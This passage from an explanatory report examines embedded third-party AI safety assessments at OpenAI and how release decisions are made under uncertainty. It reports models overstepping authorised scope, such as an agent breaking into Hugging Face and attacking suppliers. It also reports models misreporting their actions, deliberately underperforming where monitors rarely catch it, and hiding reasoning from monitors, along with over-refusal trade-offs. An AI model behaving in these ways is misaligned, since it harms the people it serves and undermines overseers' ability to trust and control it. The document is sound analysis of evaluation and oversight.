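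| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the largest team whose size is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is more than 25 times the effort of either of the first two pilots.

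Apollo will publish two reports. Its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring exercise, because readers will at least learn that something important is missing.

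The rule on staff statements is stricter. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that nobody reads the monitors' alarms at weekends. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but a reader who learns only that OpenAI would not confirm a statement about monitoring cannot tell whether the matter was trivial or serious.

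Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027.

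Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not see those results. The unredacted report, which includes them, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear Transluce's complaints about access. It could act on a serious finding, but outsiders would have to trust that it had.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about its scope.

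Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks much like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Hoping for such an offer could tempt an evaluator to stay on good terms with a developer, although refusing one is some evidence of independence.

### The dispute over employee-like access

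Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees properly. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

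Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

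The assessors' access to training data and unreleased models goes well beyond what most outside evaluators have had, and Apollo's four months could produce strong evidence on its four questions. But the assessors cannot follow a suspicion from one system to another and ask whoever is likely to know as freely as an employee can, so the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise.

The argument became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's Hugging Face report. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, and he leaves open whether that was justified. All three say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things and are a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors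 negotiating for small improvements in access, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why the auditors had to.

The dismissals could weaken the assessments, whichever side is right about them. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information may tell an assessor less than the rules allow. OpenAI could make staff less afraid to talk by publishing exactly what they may disclose.

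### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. SB 315, an Illinois law, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor might confirm that a company had published the right documents without testing how well its safeguards work.

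Neither text requires employee-like access in the passages that Charnock and colleagues quote. ITPro reports that OpenAI links its new programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces criticism but no legal penalty.

Voluntary arrangements can also put a company that admits evaluators at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. The company risks bad publicity, and a court may later order it to release their findings, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the American bank Capital One.

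### Security, delay and a small pool of evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a developer for months will probably overhear or see things outside their task, and developers worry that they could take secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, escorts, checks on notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, evaluators may be less of a risk than employees, some of whom can move straight to a rival.

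Many of these precautions also let the developer see what the evaluators are examining. An escort can hear their questions, and a company laptop can record their searches. An employee may also be reluctant to admit a fault with an escort in the room. The evaluators in the summer's monitoring exercise had both escorts and company devices. Developers could assign supervision of evaluators to a security team that does not report to the people under review.

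Assessments take up the time of engineers, lawyers and managers, and may delay other work. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these burdens, but they have no measurements to compare. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing one such incident might justify many assessments, though nobody has shown that an embedded evaluator would have prevented that one.

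The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to fix. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and every person they send to work inside a developer is unavailable for research or pre-release testing. Keeping a team the size of Apollo's at each of five developers all year would take 30 people. If they all came from the same two or three organisations, the developers would share those organisations' blind spots.

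The assistant's makers are unlikely to get a team like Apollo's. But their customer can still ask them to let the firm choose its own questions, to announce the review before it starts, and to give up the right to block the report. None of these requires more evaluators.

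## Deciding on release when the extremes remain uncertain

The makers of the office assistant have to decide whether to sell it before they know how often it fails in extreme conditions, because no test they can afford can measure this. They have options besides selling it or withholding it, and each depends on different evidence.

| Decision | What the company needs to know | For the assistant |
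|---|---|---|
| Release | Serious failures are rare enough across the whole claimed use | Enough clean three-day runs, and a filter that skilled attackers could not beat |
| Release with limits | The system is safe enough inside the limits, and the limits hold | Nobody could raise the £500 limit, even by phoning the help desk |
| Monitored use only | Someone will stop a failure before it does harm | Staff can cancel a payment before the bank sends it |
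| Retest | Another test could change the decision | 3,000 clean runs would show a failure rate below one in 1,000 |
| Withhold | Serious harm is plausible, and no limit or monitor would contain it | The assistant gets round the payment limit, and nobody knows how |

Monitoring is easy to overrate because detecting a failure does not stop it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent, meant to be training offline, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the assistant's bank sends payments after an hour, a response that slow would come too late to stop them.

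A model withheld from customers can still do harm, because staff train and test it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, therefore requires safeguards for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra even inside the company.

### Safety margins

A test score is often a lower bound on what a system can do, and systems improve between tests. Companies can allow for both by setting a warning level below the level they consider dangerous.

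Suppose the assistant's makers decide that they cannot sell it without stronger safeguards if it could steal from an account in 20% of attempts. With $800 of computing per attempt, it succeeded 10% of the time, which looks comfortable. But when colleagues hid a skill in a spare copy, the testers recovered only about two-thirds of it. If they did no better with the real product, its true success rate is 10% × 1.5, or 15%. The next test is in six months, and over the last six months updates and better harnesses raised the success rate by half. By the next test, the company should therefore expect

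10% × 1.5 × 1.5 = 22.5%.

Working backwards, the warning level is 20% ÷ 2.25, or about 9%, and the assistant has already passed it. (Multiplying works only for low rates, since a score of 60% would become 135%.)

The company could also test again sooner. Over three months at the same pace, the growth factor is √1.5, or about 1.22, and the estimate is 18%. The decision therefore depends on the test schedule and two uncertain factors, and the company should report all three next to the score.

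Developers already make some allowances of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again counts refusals as successes on its test of practical laboratory knowledge, which raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% warning level.

A safety margin can disappear quickly as models become more capable. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to do AI research. Less than eleven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had reached that level, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. For hacking skills, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the simpler precaution of planning as though every new model could reach "High".

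### Two rules for the burden of proof

A company can take precautions only when tests show that a system is dangerous, or whenever tests cannot rule out danger. Under the first rule, the assistant's makers would sell it as it is, because it scored 10% and the dangerous level is 20%. Under the second, they would strengthen the safeguards before selling it.

Which rule makes sense depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm H that otherwise has probability p, it is worth taking when

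p > C/H.

If better safeguards cost £100,000 and a wave of thefts would cost £2 million, the company should add the safeguards once the chance of thefts reaches 5%. If the thefts would cost £125,000, it should wait until the chance reaches 80%. This calculation counts everyone's losses equally, but the company pays for the safeguards and its customers would bear most of the losses from theft, so the company has a reason to prefer a rule that requires evidence of danger before it acts. A rule that requires safeguards until danger is ruled out also needs a cut-off, because nobody can rule anything out completely.

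### GPT-6 Astra and hacking

OpenAI applied the second rule to Astra's hacking skills. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The statement gave no scores or probability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

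Stronger evidence came later. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser engine, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws.

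OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

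On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical. OpenAI was right not to wait for evidence that matched the definition perfectly. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the experts' tests covered two. Irregular, the outside tester, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 realistic challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

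OpenAI released Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning, with limits and monitoring. It required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile hacking prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated attacks found new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them.

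OpenAI also admitted that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI had taken precautions because of doubt about Astra's skills, but it released the model despite doubt about the safeguards. Some difference in treatment is unavoidable, since nobody can prove that a safeguard will never fail, but the release therefore depended on a judgement about how much doubt was acceptable. OpenAI's leadership made that judgement after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, using an internal report that is only partly public.

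Two tests of whether Astra respects limits also gave conflicting results. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs in pre-release simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

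Neither test included OpenAI's normal safeguards. The institute counted completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill, and Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. OpenAI based its own test on the Hugging Face incident, which had also influenced how it prepared Astra, so the test may have been too familiar to the model. The result of zero in OpenAI's test is therefore weak evidence about other situations, as OpenAI acknowledged in a later update to the system card.

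### Thresholds judged not reached

In the same system card, OpenAI used something close to the first rule for biology, where the Critical level concerns helping an expert create a new kind of biological threat. OpenAI ran four tests of related skills. Astra scored below the warning level on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Three of the tests have comparable scores for the previous model. For Astra, the table gives the best score reported, in some cases from a version trained not to refuse.

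| Prediction task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which virus shells used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells some bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

If the testers drew out only 88% of Astra's ability on the first task, its true score would be at the warning level. On the second task, two more improvements like the last one would bring its score to the warning level. OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound but doesn't add an explicit allowance for ability the testers failed to draw out. Its warning levels may already include some margin, but they are preliminary and rest partly on a survey of 14 experts.

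Low scores are also less reassuring when a model could hide its skills. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this result is not evidence that it hid anything in the biology tests. But a company that waits for proof of danger needs a way to tell whether a model that scores low lacks a skill or is hiding it.

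According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the company now relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, supports its judgement by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies.

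A comparison like this is only as reliable as the judgement about the older model. In the 1 September system card for its next models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, explaining that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A developer that compares each model with the last should therefore revisit the whole series of judgements when it loses confidence in one of them.

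### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

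Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. Customers would value that persistence, but it may also lead a model to push past obstacles that somebody put there on purpose, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did.

In this case, test results stopped a release, but the decision was easier because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for several security incidents.

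Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. According to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. The press reports give no scores or pass mark, so readers cannot tell which.

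### The costs of caution

Safeguards also hinder people with harmless purposes. OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. If this happens to a business using Astra through its own software, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

SecureBio's tests show the trade-off in biology. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. If real requests resemble SecureBio's and there are 10,000 harmless ones for every harmful one, Astra refuses about 2,200 more harmless requests than Sol for each additional harmful one it stops. That may be justified if the harmful answer could help start an epidemic, but not if it contains only textbook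 information.

Giving different users different access can reduce this drawback. OpenAI tested Astra on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of them with ordinary access and 92% with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. But vetting does not remove the risk of misuse, because accounts can be stolen. If 100 organisations have access and each has an independent 1% chance of having an account stolen in a given year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will that year.

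### Learning from a limited release

Delaying release also postpones the discovery of failures that appear only in real use. The company that makes the assistant could start with 100 firms instead of 10,000. At 30 invoices a day each, those firms would send 90,000 invoices in a month. If the assistant makes an unapproved payment on one invoice in 10,000, the company should expect about nine such payments, costing at most £4,500 under the £500 limit. A full release would produce about 900 in the same month, costing up to £450,000. The small release would almost certainly reveal the problem, and the company could refund everyone.

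This argument fails when nobody can undo the harm. The company can refund a payment, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. One of OpenAI's disaster scenarios is an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used systems.

Suppose one in every 100 million uses of a system would cause an irreversible disaster. A limited release of 3 million uses has a 3% chance of causing one. If nothing happens, the company can conclude only that the rate is probably below one in a million. It might then expand to 300 million uses, which would have a 95% chance of causing a disaster. The limited release would have exposed people to risk without giving a useful warning.

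A limited release can still help if such a disaster has warning signs, such as dangerous attempts that a monitor blocks. If there are no warning signs, the company needs strong evidence before the first user gets access, or it must leave the dangerous capability out of the release.

### Questions to ask about a release decision

1. What result would have changed the decision, and did the company write it down before the test?
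2. How much did the company allow for weak elicitation and for growth before the next test, and where did those figures come from?
3. Did it demand evidence as strong for the safeguards as for the system's dangerous skills?
4. Did the testers examine the version and the safeguards that customers will get?
5. Which failures could nobody undo, and what would prevent the first one?
6. What would make the company restrict or withdraw the system after release, and how quickly could it do so?
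7. Who had the power to stop the release, and did any of them object?
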